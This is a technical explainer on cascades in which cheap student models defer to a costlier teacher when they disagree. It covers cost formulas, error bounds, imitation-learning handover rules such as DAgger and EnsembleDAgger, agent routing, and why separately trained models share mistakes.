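If the teacher labels the held-out sample, the bound covers only the students' mismatches with the teacher. With independent labels, the clinic can also work out whether deferral costs any accuracy compared with sending everything to the teacher. Kolawole and colleagues derive the difference:

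extra error = (students' error rate on kept inputs − teacher's error rate on the same inputs) × share of inputs kept

Deferred inputs don't affect the comparison with the teacher alone, because the teacher answers them either way. The students made 20 errors on the 820 messages they kept. If the teacher would have mislabelled 8 of those messages, the combined system makes 12 more errors per 1,000 messages than the teacher alone. If the teacher would have mislabelled 25 of them, the combined system is more accurate.

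All of these error estimates depend on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the held-out sample. Suppose the sample contained none of the normal Fahrenheit readings that the students all mislabel as urgent. If such messages later make up 5% of those the students answer, the error rate on answered messages rises from 2.4% to 7.3%, more than twice the 3.5% bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly for the sample.

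A shift in the mix of messages can cause more disagreement, but the extra deferrals do not restore the guarantee. To restore it, the clinic would need a fresh labelled sample from the new mix.

### What the rule costs

Let *k* be the number of students, *g* the price of one student's answer as a fraction of the price of a teacher's answer, and *d* the deferral rate. Every input goes to all *k* students, and a share *d* also goes to the teacher. If the students run one after another, the average cost per input, in units of one teacher call, is

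cost = *kg* + *d*

If three students each cost 1/25 as much per input as the teacher, and 20% of inputs are deferred, the total cost is 3/25 + 0.20 = 0.32, or about a third, of the cost of sending every input to the teacher.

The system saves money only if the deferral rate *d* is below 1 − *kg*, which is 88% for the students in this example. If each student cost a fifth of a teacher call, the three would cost 0.6 of a teacher call per input, and the system would have to defer less than 40% of inputs. An extra student adds *g* to the cost of every input. Under a unanimity rule, it can also raise the deferral rate, because it can only break agreements among the others.

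Kolawole and colleagues quote 2024 prices that give an example of *kg*. Three small models, of 8 or 9 billion parameters, cost $0.18, $0.30 and $0.10 per million tokens, while a large model of 405 billion parameters cost $5.00. If all the answers were equally long, calling each small model once would cost 0.116 times as much as one call to the large model. The small models would be relatively cheaper if the large model wrote out long reasoning before answering.

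Running the students at the same time can make the system faster. Kolawole and colleagues represent this with a number ρ, which is 0 if the models run one after another and 1 if they run fully in parallel. In their first equation, *k* models cost *k*^(1−ρ) times as much as one, so the average cost should be

cost = *k*^(1−ρ) *g* + *d*

Their Proposition 4.1 has *k*^ρ instead, in both the preprint and the journal version. That would reverse the effect of running in parallel. For three students that run one after another, it gives a cost of 0.24 in the example above, instead of the correct 0.32.

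Running the students in parallel saves time, but it doesn't reduce computation or the bill from a provider that charges per token. An engineer estimating spending should therefore use *kg* + *d* even if all the students run at once. Soiffer and colleagues add up the computation of all the small models but treat them as parallel when measuring delay. A deferred input still takes longer than it would without the students, because the teacher starts only after they have finished.

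For cross-model perplexity, Gorbett and Jana use the stronger model both to read the first model's answers and to answer the deferred questions. If reading an answer takes a fraction *r* of the compute of a full teacher call, the total is *g* + *r* + *d*. Reading is much more efficient than writing because the model can process all the tokens in one pass, but the system has to do it for every input, even those it does not defer. Gorbett and Jana describe the added compute as negligible for multiple-choice questions and more substantial for mathematics problems, where the first model's working can run to 256 tokens.

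## How well does disagreement catch a cheap model's errors?

On most tasks researchers have tried, disagreement identifies a cheap model's errors better than the model's own confidence does, though the advantage is often small and confidence is sometimes better. Deferral is worthwhile only if the teacher can correct those errors and the extra models cost less than the teacher calls they avoid. Some published savings look smaller with these conditions in mind.

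Most of the experiments used ready-made models from several developers instead of students distilled from one teacher. Students trained on the same labels probably share more mistakes, so the clinic's ensemble may do somewhat worse than these results suggest.

### Votes among ready-made models

Kolawole and colleagues tested their voting cascade on two sets of photographs and three language tasks. They call a deferral rule "safe" if errors on the inputs it keeps stay within a set tolerance, so the cascade's error rate can exceed the large model's by at most that tolerance. A safe rule might still defer nearly everything, but on ImageNet some ensembles kept up to 90% of the images.

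The main baseline was Wisdom of Committees, an earlier cascade that defers when its confidence is low. Voting was usually one or two percentage points more accurate for the same computation. Kolawole and colleagues attribute part of this gain to combining several models' answers, so it doesn't measure how much better the deferral decisions were.

This comparison, which counts arithmetic operations, also assumes that an ensemble needs no more of them than one of its members. Running the members in parallel can make the ensemble as fast as a single member, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Kolawole and colleagues calculate that the assumption matters little when each small model needs at most a fiftieth of the large model's computation.

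Their largest saving on communication does not depend on running models in parallel. They simulated small models on a phone or similar device that sends only deferred inputs to a cloud server. This cut communication by a factor of 14 on film reviews, 8 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. The factor of 14 reflects the share of film reviews the system deferred, which was 7%, or about one in 14.

The savings on rented hardware are less certain. Kolawole and colleagues put each tier of models on its own type of GPU (the chip that runs them), with cheaper GPUs for smaller models. Their published totals equal the sum of each GPU's hourly price multiplied by the share of inputs that finish at its tier. But an input that finishes at the third tier has also used the first two, so the totals in the fourth column below include every tier an input passes through.

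| Task | Finished at first tier | Published cost ($/hour) | Cost of every tier used | Largest model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 73% | 0.79 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| ImageNet photographs | 52% | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Choosing a sentence's continuation | 71% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | 93% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Financial tweets | 65% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When the full cost is charged, the saving on CIFAR-10 falls from threefold to twofold, and the saving on financial tweets almost disappears. Both cost columns also assume that one GPU can run all the models in a tier at the required rate.

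Kolawole and colleagues report that voting among paid language models matched the accuracy of three other cascades on school mathematics, questions about conversations, legal texts and news headlines, at prices 2 to 25 times lower. Voting required no training. FrugalGPT, one of the three, trains a scoring model for each tier on at least 500 examples. AutoMix has each model check its own answer eight times and trains a router on the results. The third samples several answers from one model and checks whether they are consistent.

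At the prices given earlier, and with answers of equal length, even a system that never deferred could cut the cost of calling the large model every time by at most a factor of 8.6, whether or not its three small models ran in parallel. The 25-fold figure therefore does not describe that saving.

### Comparing written answers

Soiffer and colleagues tested agreement in meaning with ensembles of three small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The systems deferred to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares the systems at 40% of the computation needed to run every input through the large model. The confidence baseline uses the probabilities a single small model gives to the tokens in its answer.

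| Task and measure | Agreement in meaning | One model's confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English (learned quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement did better than confidence on three of the four tasks, but two of those differences were only two or three thousandths. Gaps that small are weak evidence, because Soiffer and colleagues chose the best configuration of each kind by its measured performance. The differences in speed were larger. On the passage questions, the ensemble reached 98% of the large model's quality in 163 milliseconds per answer, against 221 for the confidence baseline and 410 for the large model. Those times assume that the small models run in parallel,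 and Soiffer and colleagues warn that running them one after another could cancel the benefit.

An ensemble can score well because it picks the best of three answers, even if its deferral decisions are no better. One of the smaller experiments removes this effect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every answer that the system kept, and the system used a weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model only to check for disagreement. On German to French translation, quality averaged over all deferral rates was 0.613 with random deferral, 0.626 with the first model's confidence and 0.631 with disagreement. A second model can therefore improve deferral even if its answers are worse than the first model's.

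Disagreement was no longer a useful signal on trivia questions. The answers were usually one to three tokens long, and only one of the small models was reasonably accurate. The others disagreed with it so often that their disagreement did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Gorbett and Jana also found that the best signal depends on the task. They tested cross-model perplexity on pairs drawn from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. Cross-model perplexity is high when a second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions with no passage to consult, the first model's entropy was slightly better, at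 0.78 against 0.75.

On MMLU, the second model did not have to be much stronger. Qwen 7B's perplexity on answers from OLMo, a model of the same size from another developer, had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy scored 0.50, which is chance. On trivia questions that came with a passage, a stronger second model helped. Qwen's perplexity on answers from Mistral 7B, whose accuracy was within a percentage point of Qwen's, scored only 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

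Checking whether the second model gives the same final answer worked much better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.90. But this requires the second model to write an answer to every question. If the second model is the teacher, the system has already made the call that deferral was supposed to avoid.

### Errors that the teacher can fix

A student's error is worth deferring only if the teacher would get the answer right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured how much this matters. They drew ten answers to each question from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. This is disagreement within one model, but the same distinction applies to an ensemble. The larger model was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Their accuracy figures for 250 school mathematics problems imply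 this split:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.87 for identifying the small model's 157 errors, but only 0.73 for identifying the 50 that the large model would fix. The second test counts the 107 questions that both models got wrong as questions the system should not defer, but the small model's answers may vary just as much on those as on the other 50.

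Even a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the second test if it had no information about the large model. It would rank all 157 errors above all the correct answers, but could not separate the 50 fixable errors from the other 107. The lower figure is therefore a poor measure of how well disagreement detects errors, but it is closer to what an engineer paying for deferrals needs to know, because deferring every error here would waste about two thirds of the calls.

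This teacher was unusually weak, getting 48% of the problems right, while Qwen 7B got 90% on the same benchmark in Gorbett and Jana's tests. A perfect teacher could fix every error, which would make the two tests identical. But in a preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, both Gemma models failed on 72% of the questions because neither had learned the facts. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore abandoned the benchmark.

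Deferral still improved accuracy on the mathematics problems. When the system deferred the 56% of questions with the most disagreement, it got 52.8% right. Deferring the same number at random gave 43.5%, and sending everything to the large model gave 48.4%. The system could beat the large model because it did not defer some of the 22 questions that only the small model answered correctly.

Sampling ten small-model answers and deferring on disagreement also took more compute than answering every question with the large model. If a large-model answer takes 12 times as much compute as a small-model answer, in line with the models' sizes, the ten samples plus the deferrals took 16.7 units per question, against 12 for the large model. With five samples, compute fell to 11.6 units and accuracy was 52.0%. An ensemble of three or five students uses a similar fixed amount of compute on every input.

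Pishehvar and colleagues also tested whether disagreement gives any information beyond how hard a question looks. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A simple formula based on the number of digits and operations, which doesn't require running a model, scored 0.84 and 0.83. On the school mathematics problems, disagreement scored 0.87 and the number of steps in the reference solution only 0.65, so the samples did add information there. The researchers know of no earlier study of cascades that made this check. The clinic could similarly test whether message length predicts errors as well as disagreement among its three students does.

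### Predicting disagreement with the teacher

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, trained a predictor to estimate where the large model would improve on the small one. Their deferral score is

score = P(large model's answer differs from the small model's) − P(two answers from the large model differ)

Suppose the large model would disagree with the small model's answer 90% of the time. If two of the large model's own answers to the same input differ only 10% of the time, the score is 0.8 and the system should probably defer. If they differ 85% of the time, the score is only 0.05. The large model is then likely to give a different answer from the small model's, but there is little reason to expect a better one.

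To train the predictor, Noorani and colleagues collect several answers from both models on a set of training questions and record which ones differ. They then train it to estimate both probabilities from the small model's internal activations. Training doesn't require correct labels. At run time, the predictor needs one answer from the small model and none from the large one. The score equals the true gain in accuracy if the large model gives each answer with exactly the probability that the answer is correct, and it becomes less reliable as the large model's probabilities move away from this match.

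The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system defers 20% of inputs.

| Deferral score | Mathematics | Database queries | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 38.0 | 49.9 | 44.7 |
| Small model's token entropy | 46.8 | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Predicted correctness, trained on labels | 46.0 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Predicted disagreement only | 46.4 | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| Predicted disagreement minus large model's own | 51.3 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
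| Exact knowledge of the gain | 57.8 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

Subtracting the large model's disagreement with itself helped a lot on mathematics but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The full score also did better than a predictor trained on correct labels, because that predictor estimates only whether the small model is wrong. The full score's advantage depends on deferring few questions. When Noorani and colleagues estimated the underlying probabilities from many samples, the small model's true chance of being wrong worked slightly better than the full score at very high deferral rates. At those rates, it matters more not to defer questions that only the small model gets right.

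Comparing eight answers from the small model nearly matched the predictor on mathematics, with 56.8% correct against 57.5% at the same deferral rate. On programs, it reached 49.4%, against the predictor's 52.0%. Programs that look different can behave identically, which makes it hard to count how many of the eight agree.

This approach would let the clinic replace three students with one student and a small predictor. The engineers already have the teacher's labels for the archive, but they would need several teacher answers per message to measure how often those answers differ. The predictor would repeat the teacher's confident mistakes, since it counts a student's correct answer as an error whenever the teacher consistently gives a different one. It could also fail on messages unlike those in the archive, where a second student might have disagreed with the first because it had learned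 a different rule.

### Several small models or one larger model

The clinic could also spend the money for three students on one larger student and defer when its confidence is low. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made the case for this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, which compared ensembles of image classifiers with larger single networks of similar accuracy. The larger networks were about as robust as the ensembles and about as good at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Differences among the ensemble members did not meaningfully improve that detection.

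Soiffer and colleagues got a more favourable result with ensembles of language models. They compared three models totalling 7.1 billion parameters with one Llama model of 8.0 billion on the passage questions, and three models totalling 3.3 billion with one Qwen model of 3.1 billion on German to French translation. Without deferral, both ensembles gave worse answers than the single models. As the deferral rate rose, the ensembles surpassed the single models because they were better at selecting which inputs to defer.

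Both results can be right. An image classifier gives a probability to each label, which directly measures its confidence in the answer. A language model's token probabilities also depend on how many ways the same answer can be worded, so a second model may add more information. The ensembles in Soiffer and colleagues' tests also mixed models from different developers. Three students that differ only in their random seeds might have less of an advantage over a larger student.

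### Estimating the error rate without labels

Disagreement can also be used to estimate how often a model is wrong. In the threshold example, two students disagreed as often as one of them was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that this nearly holds for ordinary neural networks. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in training, and the two copies disagreed on unlabelled test images at a rate close to their error rate.

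They explain this by calibration. An ensemble made by training the network a very large number of times is calibrated if, across all the cases where 80% of the runs give some label, that label is right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

Suppose the runs split 80 to 20 on 200 of the clinic's 1,000 messages and all agree on the other 800. Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the 200, which is 64 messages. If the ensemble is calibrated, the majority label is right on 160 of the 200 and wrong on 40. A single run is then wrong on 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 40 = 64 messages. Calibration also requires the runs to make no errors on the other 800, so the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 6.4%.

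Now suppose all the runs give the same wrong label on 40 of those 800 messages. Two runs still disagree on 6.4% of messages, but each is wrong on 10.4%. The estimate misses the same errors as the deferral rule, because the runs agree on them.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this difficulty in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showing that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an engineer most needs a reliable estimate. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels, and with those labels the engineer could measure the error rate directly. A rise in disagreement among the clinic's students is a good reason to label a fresh sample of messages, but a steady disagreement rate does not show that their error rate has stayed the same.

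## What changes when the students act over many steps?

A student that drives a car partly determines its own next input, because each turn of the wheel changes what the camera shows, whereas a clinic student's mistake on one message has no effect on the next. If the car drifts towards the verge, the student gets a view that a good driver rarely sees, so its training data contain few examples of it. The student is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take the car even further from familiar views. Researchers call this compounding error. A policy is a model that chooses actions, and imitation learning trains a policy to copy a teacher's actions.

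Suppose a student makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 states that its teacher visits, where a state is the situation at one step. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the student would average 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If it got every step wrong after its first mistake, the averages would be 4.9 and 18.8. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student with error rate ε on the teacher's states can make up to *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the mistakes.

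More demonstrations from the teacher may not help. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to copy a person's steering. Extra laps of the person's driving did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its demonstrations never included being right up against one, and the student often got stuck there.

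### Training on the student's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a student on its actions.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and return to step 2.

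After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the student no longer fell off the kart track.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the students will satisfy

student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any policy in the student's class could achieve on the states visited during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the earlier one that grows with *T*². The proof also assumes that the training objective has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks.

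DAgger requires the teacher to label every state the student visits, and it puts a half-trained student in control, which is dangerous in a real car. Later versions therefore choose at each step whether the student or the teacher acts. The main purpose of this choice is to collect training data safely, but it is also a deferral rule, and some forms of it can run after training.

### Closeness and variance

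In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed SafeDAgger, in which the student acts only if its action is close to the teacher's. In their driving simulator, steering ran from −1 to 1, and the two actions had to be within 0.05 of each other. About 78% of the training examples passed this test.

Applying the rule directly would require the teacher's action at every step, so Zhang and Cho trained a small network to predict from the student's internal activations whether the student would pass. On test tracks, the network handed control to the teacher 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. With these handovers, a student trained only on the teacher's own driving drove perfectly. A version that predicted the gap one second ahead gave similar results, which matters if the teacher is a person who needs time to take the wheel.

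Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that a fixed limit on the gap is too strict in some places and too loose in others. A small steering error is harmless on an open road but can cause a crash beside a wall. They replace the single student with an ensemble and let its average action control the system only if it passes two tests:

- The average action is within a set distance of the teacher's.
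- The variance of the students' actions is below a threshold.

The variance test is meant to detect danger without prior knowledge of which states are dangerous. Menda and colleagues assume that a good teacher avoids danger, so states missing from its demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous. Students tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, so high variance should indicate that danger is near.

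This assumption fails at what they call bottlenecks, where the teacher must pass close to danger to reach its goal. Suppose every route in the training data crosses a narrow bridge. The students agree closely on how to steer there, so the variance is low, but an error too small to matter elsewhere could send the car over the edge. Conversely, in an empty car park that no demonstration included, the students may disagree and call the teacher even though almost any action would be safe.

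Menda and colleagues also assume that the teacher mostly has one preferred action in each state. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a student trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, which is straight ahead. Several students could all learn this, and their low variance would let them drive into the obstacle.

### Testing the two rules

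Menda and colleagues first compared the rules on a simulated inverted pendulum, using an ensemble of ten networks. The pendulum's state is only two numbers, its angle and its speed of rotation, so they could map where each rule let the students act. The teacher was a formula that balances the pendulum with limited force, and even the teacher cannot recover from some states.

In each round of training, the thresholds were set so that both rules let the students act in the same share of all possible states. Under the variance rule, these were mostly states near the training examples. The closeness rule also let the students act in some unfamiliar and often dangerous states, where their action happened to match the teacher's by chance. A match in one state is little evidence of a match in the next, where the students may be far off. Under the variance rule, the students also learned to balance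 the pendulum from many more starting points.

In a second test, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance and ran a six-round training process 30 times. Under the variance rule, the pendulum never entered a state from which the teacher could not recover, but under the closeness rule it sometimes did, at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold reduced these failures but made the students learn less. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the variance rule, because its threshold let the students act in far fewer states, but the students still learned more under it.

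The next test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and an ensemble of five networks. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule alone and five pairs of thresholds for the two rules together. They measured how well the students ran alone after each round, and how well the students and teacher ran together. HalfCheetah has no clear definition of an unsafe state, so they treated a high score for the students and teacher together as a sign that the system was avoiding bad states.

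For the same combined score, the variance rule produced better students than the closeness rule. Using both rules always improved the combined score, as expected, since the teacher then acts whenever either rule calls for it. But the students themselves did better with both rules than with the variance rule alone at only one of the five pairs of thresholds, and only slightly. The closeness rule is therefore mainly an extra safeguard for familiar states where the students agree on an action far from the teacher's.

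A system that is trying to avoid calls to the teacher cannot use that safeguard. Menda and colleagues suggest that their method can save calls because it needs the teacher's action only when the variance is low. But the teacher has to act when the variance is high, which also takes a call, so using both tests requires the teacher at every step. With the variance test alone, the system calls the teacher only when the students disagree. A trained predictor such as Zhang and Cho's also saves calls, but it can be wrong in states unlike those it was trained on.

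### Thresholds, risk and novelty

The clinic can set its threshold from a batch of recent messages, but a system that acts over many steps has no fixed batch to use, because changing the threshold changes who is in control and therefore which states the system reaches. Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing their thresholds.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets the disagreement threshold using a human driver's takeovers. The person watches the student drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands back control once the car is safe again. At each takeover, the system records the variance among the students' actions. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, because the later takeovers involve the students closest to the finished version.

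Because the threshold is an average, some of the takeovers used to compute it happened at lower variance. If the recorded values were 2, 4, 6 and 8, the threshold would be 5, and a system that deferred only above it would have missed two of the four takeovers. Takeovers at very low variance would be especially worth reviewing, because the models may have agreed on an error. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to predict where the trained student would drive badly and reported that it was informative. They left its use in handing over control to future work.

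Some methods let the person decide when to take over, because frequent automatic switching makes a car hard to drive. When the driver turns the wheel, the car may follow the student's action instead, so the controls seem to lag and the driver starts to overcorrect. Even with no person involved, switching between two policies can make a system unstable when each policy alone would keep it stable. A deferral rule for a system that acts over many steps therefore has to limit the number of handovers as well as the share of steps it defers.

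*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) addresses bottlenecks by estimating risk as well as novelty, within a budget for the teacher's help. On the narrow bridge, a low predicted chance of crossing safely could trigger a handover to the teacher even though the students agree. But the risk estimate is also learned, and it may be least reliable for accidents that are rare or absent in the training data.

In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) measure novelty with two networks instead of an ensemble of students. They fix one network with random weights and train the other to reproduce its outputs on the states in the training data. The trained network should match the fixed one on familiar states and do worse on unfamiliar ones, so a large mismatch hands control to the teacher. The teacher keeps control until the mismatch has stayed low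 for a set number of steps.

They compared this rule on three simulated tasks with EnsembleDAgger, which used both of its tests. The teacher was an existing policy or a program.

| Task and measure | Score: EnsembleDAgger | Score: novelty rule | Handovers: EnsembleDAgger | Handovers: novelty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (share of laps completed) | 0.952 | 0.944 | 2,785 | 368 |
| HalfCheetah (reward) | 2,489 | 2,490 | 1,452 | 708 |
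| Maze (share of goals reached) | 0.626 | 0.717 | 2,871 | 1,214 |

The novelty rule performed much better in the maze and about the same on the other two tasks, with fewer handovers on all three. This does not show that novelty is a better signal than variance, because EnsembleDAgger also hands over control when the students' action differs from the teacher's, and it has no minimum length for the teacher's turn. Biré and colleagues found that the minimum length itself reduces handovers, and an engineer could add one to a variance rule.

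Novelty scores and disagreement can also detect different problems. A novelty score might flag the Fahrenheit reading that the clinic's students all mislabel, because it is far higher than any temperature in the archive. But if the message about bleeding gums and an appointment contains only familiar words and phrases, the students' disagreement would be the more useful signal.

### Language-model agents

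A language model that shops online or operates software also acts over many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest of the task. The wrong step is often hard to identify, because several routes may lead to the goal and an action that looks sensible may cause a failure much later. A deferral rule is therefore difficult to train on labels of right and wrong steps.

Noorani and colleagues avoid needing such labels by applying their disagreement predictor at each step. The smaller model proposes an action. If the predicted disagreement minus the stronger model's disagreement with itself is high enough, the stronger model takes that step instead, and the smaller model continues from the result. Two actions count as the same if they would change the environment in the same way.

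Compounding error affects the predictor too. Once the stronger model starts to intervene, the agent reaches states that the smaller model would not have reached alone. Noorani and colleagues therefore collect data in rounds, as in DAgger. The smaller model takes every step in the first round. In later rounds, they use the current predictor, with some randomness, to choose which model acts, and they retrain the predictor on the data from all rounds. At each state visited, they draw ten actions from each model, so training takes many calls to the stronger model.

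They tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches an instruction. The smaller model was Qwen3-8B, and the stronger one was a policy trained specifically for the task. The table shows the percentage of 200 tasks completed successfully when the stronger model took about 20%, 40% or 60% of the steps.

| Deferral score | 20% of steps | 40% of steps | 60% of steps |
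|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of steps | 16.0 | 20.0 | 50.5 |
| Smaller model's token entropy | 4.0 | 15.0 | 40.5 |
| Disagreement among ten samples from the smaller model | 4.5 | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| Predicted disagreement only | 6.5 | 26.0 | 71.5 |
| Predicted disagreement minus stronger model's own | 21.0 | 46.0 | 76.5 |

Disagreement among the smaller model's samples did worse than choosing steps at random. With 200 tasks, chance could explain the gaps at 40% and perhaps 60%, but is unlikely to explain the gap at 20%. Disagreement may have done worse because an agent can word a search in several equally good ways, which counts as disagreement, while a firmly learned mistake produces the same wrong action in all ten samples. Sampling had worked well on the mathematics problems, where each question has one correct answer and the samples are easy to compare.

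Subtracting the stronger model's disagreement with itself made a large difference at 20% and 40%. At 60%, using the full score still led to slightly more completed tasks, but using predicted disagreement alone gave a higher average task score (0.88 against 0.83). The better choice at 60% therefore depends on how much a partly correct purchase is worth.

In a second test, the agents called software functions over several turns, with GPT-5-mini as the stronger model. Both versions of the predictor did better than the best alternative that needed no labels, but the subtraction made almost no difference. Noorani and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model also struggling with the tasks. The test had only 40 tasks, so this result is less certain than the one from WebShop.

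Neither test included an ensemble of separately trained students. Such students might disagree at steps where ten samples from one model all repeat the same mistake, but their disagreement could also cause more false alarms where several actions are equally good.

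## Why do separately trained models make the same mistake?

Suppose three students each mislabel 10% of the clinic's messages, and the only labels are "routine" and "urgent". If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of messages (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and all three are right on 72.9%. They therefore agree on 73% of messages, and only 0.14% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

The students' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose each of the three students has a 5% chance of error on nine messages in ten and a 55% chance on the tenth. Each student's overall error rate is still 10%, but 2.1% of unanimous answers are wrong, about 15 times the share if errors were fully independent. If all three students fail on the same 5% of messages and err independently on the rest, with each student's overall error rate still 10%, then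 5.8% of unanimous answers are wrong.

| Errors of the three students | Deferred, per 1,000 messages | Agreed and right | Agreed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 270 | 729 | 1 |
| More likely on a hard tenth | 202 | 781 | 17 |
| Shared on 5%, independent elsewhere | 142 | 808 | 50 |

The ensemble with the most agreed errors also makes the fewest calls to the teacher, so a low deferral rate can be a bad sign. Adding students helps if the errors are concentrated in a hard tenth of the messages, since ten students would then all be wrong together on only 0.03% of messages. It doesn't help if the students all fail on the same messages, since ten would still all be wrong together on 5%. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong would then rise from 5.8% to 8.3%, because each extra student makes some errors of its own, which break up correct agreements but never the shared errors.

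### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to one specification and the system uses the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes such systems without assuming that the programs fail independently. Hardware engineers often made that assumption about duplicate parts, and it was easy to extend it to programs.

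Their model carries over to students. Imagine every student that the clinic's training method could produce, one for each random seed. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of these students that get it wrong. If the engineers pick *n* students at random, the chance that all of them are wrong on this particular input is θ(*x*)ⁿ. For an input drawn at random, the chance is the average of that quantity over all inputs:

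P(all *n* students wrong) = average of θ(*x*)ⁿ

For two students, this equals

P(both wrong) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the example with the hard tenth, the average difficulty is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0225. Two students are therefore both wrong on 3.25% of messages, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Their errors would be independent only if the variance were zero, with every input equally hard. A low error rate is not evidence of independence, because easy inputs can vary in difficulty too.

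The students tend to get the same messages wrong because some messages are hard for all of them. For any one message, one student's error doesn't affect the chance that another errs. But when one student is wrong, the message is more likely to be hard, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. In the example, a student is wrong on 10% of all messages, 32.5% of those that another student gets wrong, and 52% of those that two others get wrong.

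The gap between the two models can be very large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they made up plausible values. In one example, programs failed on about one input in 5,000 on average, and no input caused more than a tenth of them to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. A failure rate below one in a billion required 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough under independence.

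If more than half the students get an input wrong, adding members makes a majority vote more likely to get it wrong too. On the hard tenth, one student is wrong 55% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 57% of the time, and a very large ensemble would be wrong on nearly all of it. Deferral raises the threshold for error above one half. If the system keeps an answer only when at least 80% of a very large ensemble supports it, the remaining agreed errors are on inputs that more than 80% of students get wrong. Under a unanimity rule, adding students eventually removes every agreed error except those on inputs that all possible students get wrong.

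Two labels are the worst case, because students that are wrong must all give the same answer. If the clinic sorted messages into ten categories, students could choose different wrong categories, and the system would then defer the message. With ten categories, the average of θ(*x*)ⁿ would be an upper limit on how often the students agree on a wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

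In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 people in computer science classes at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program.

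The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together.

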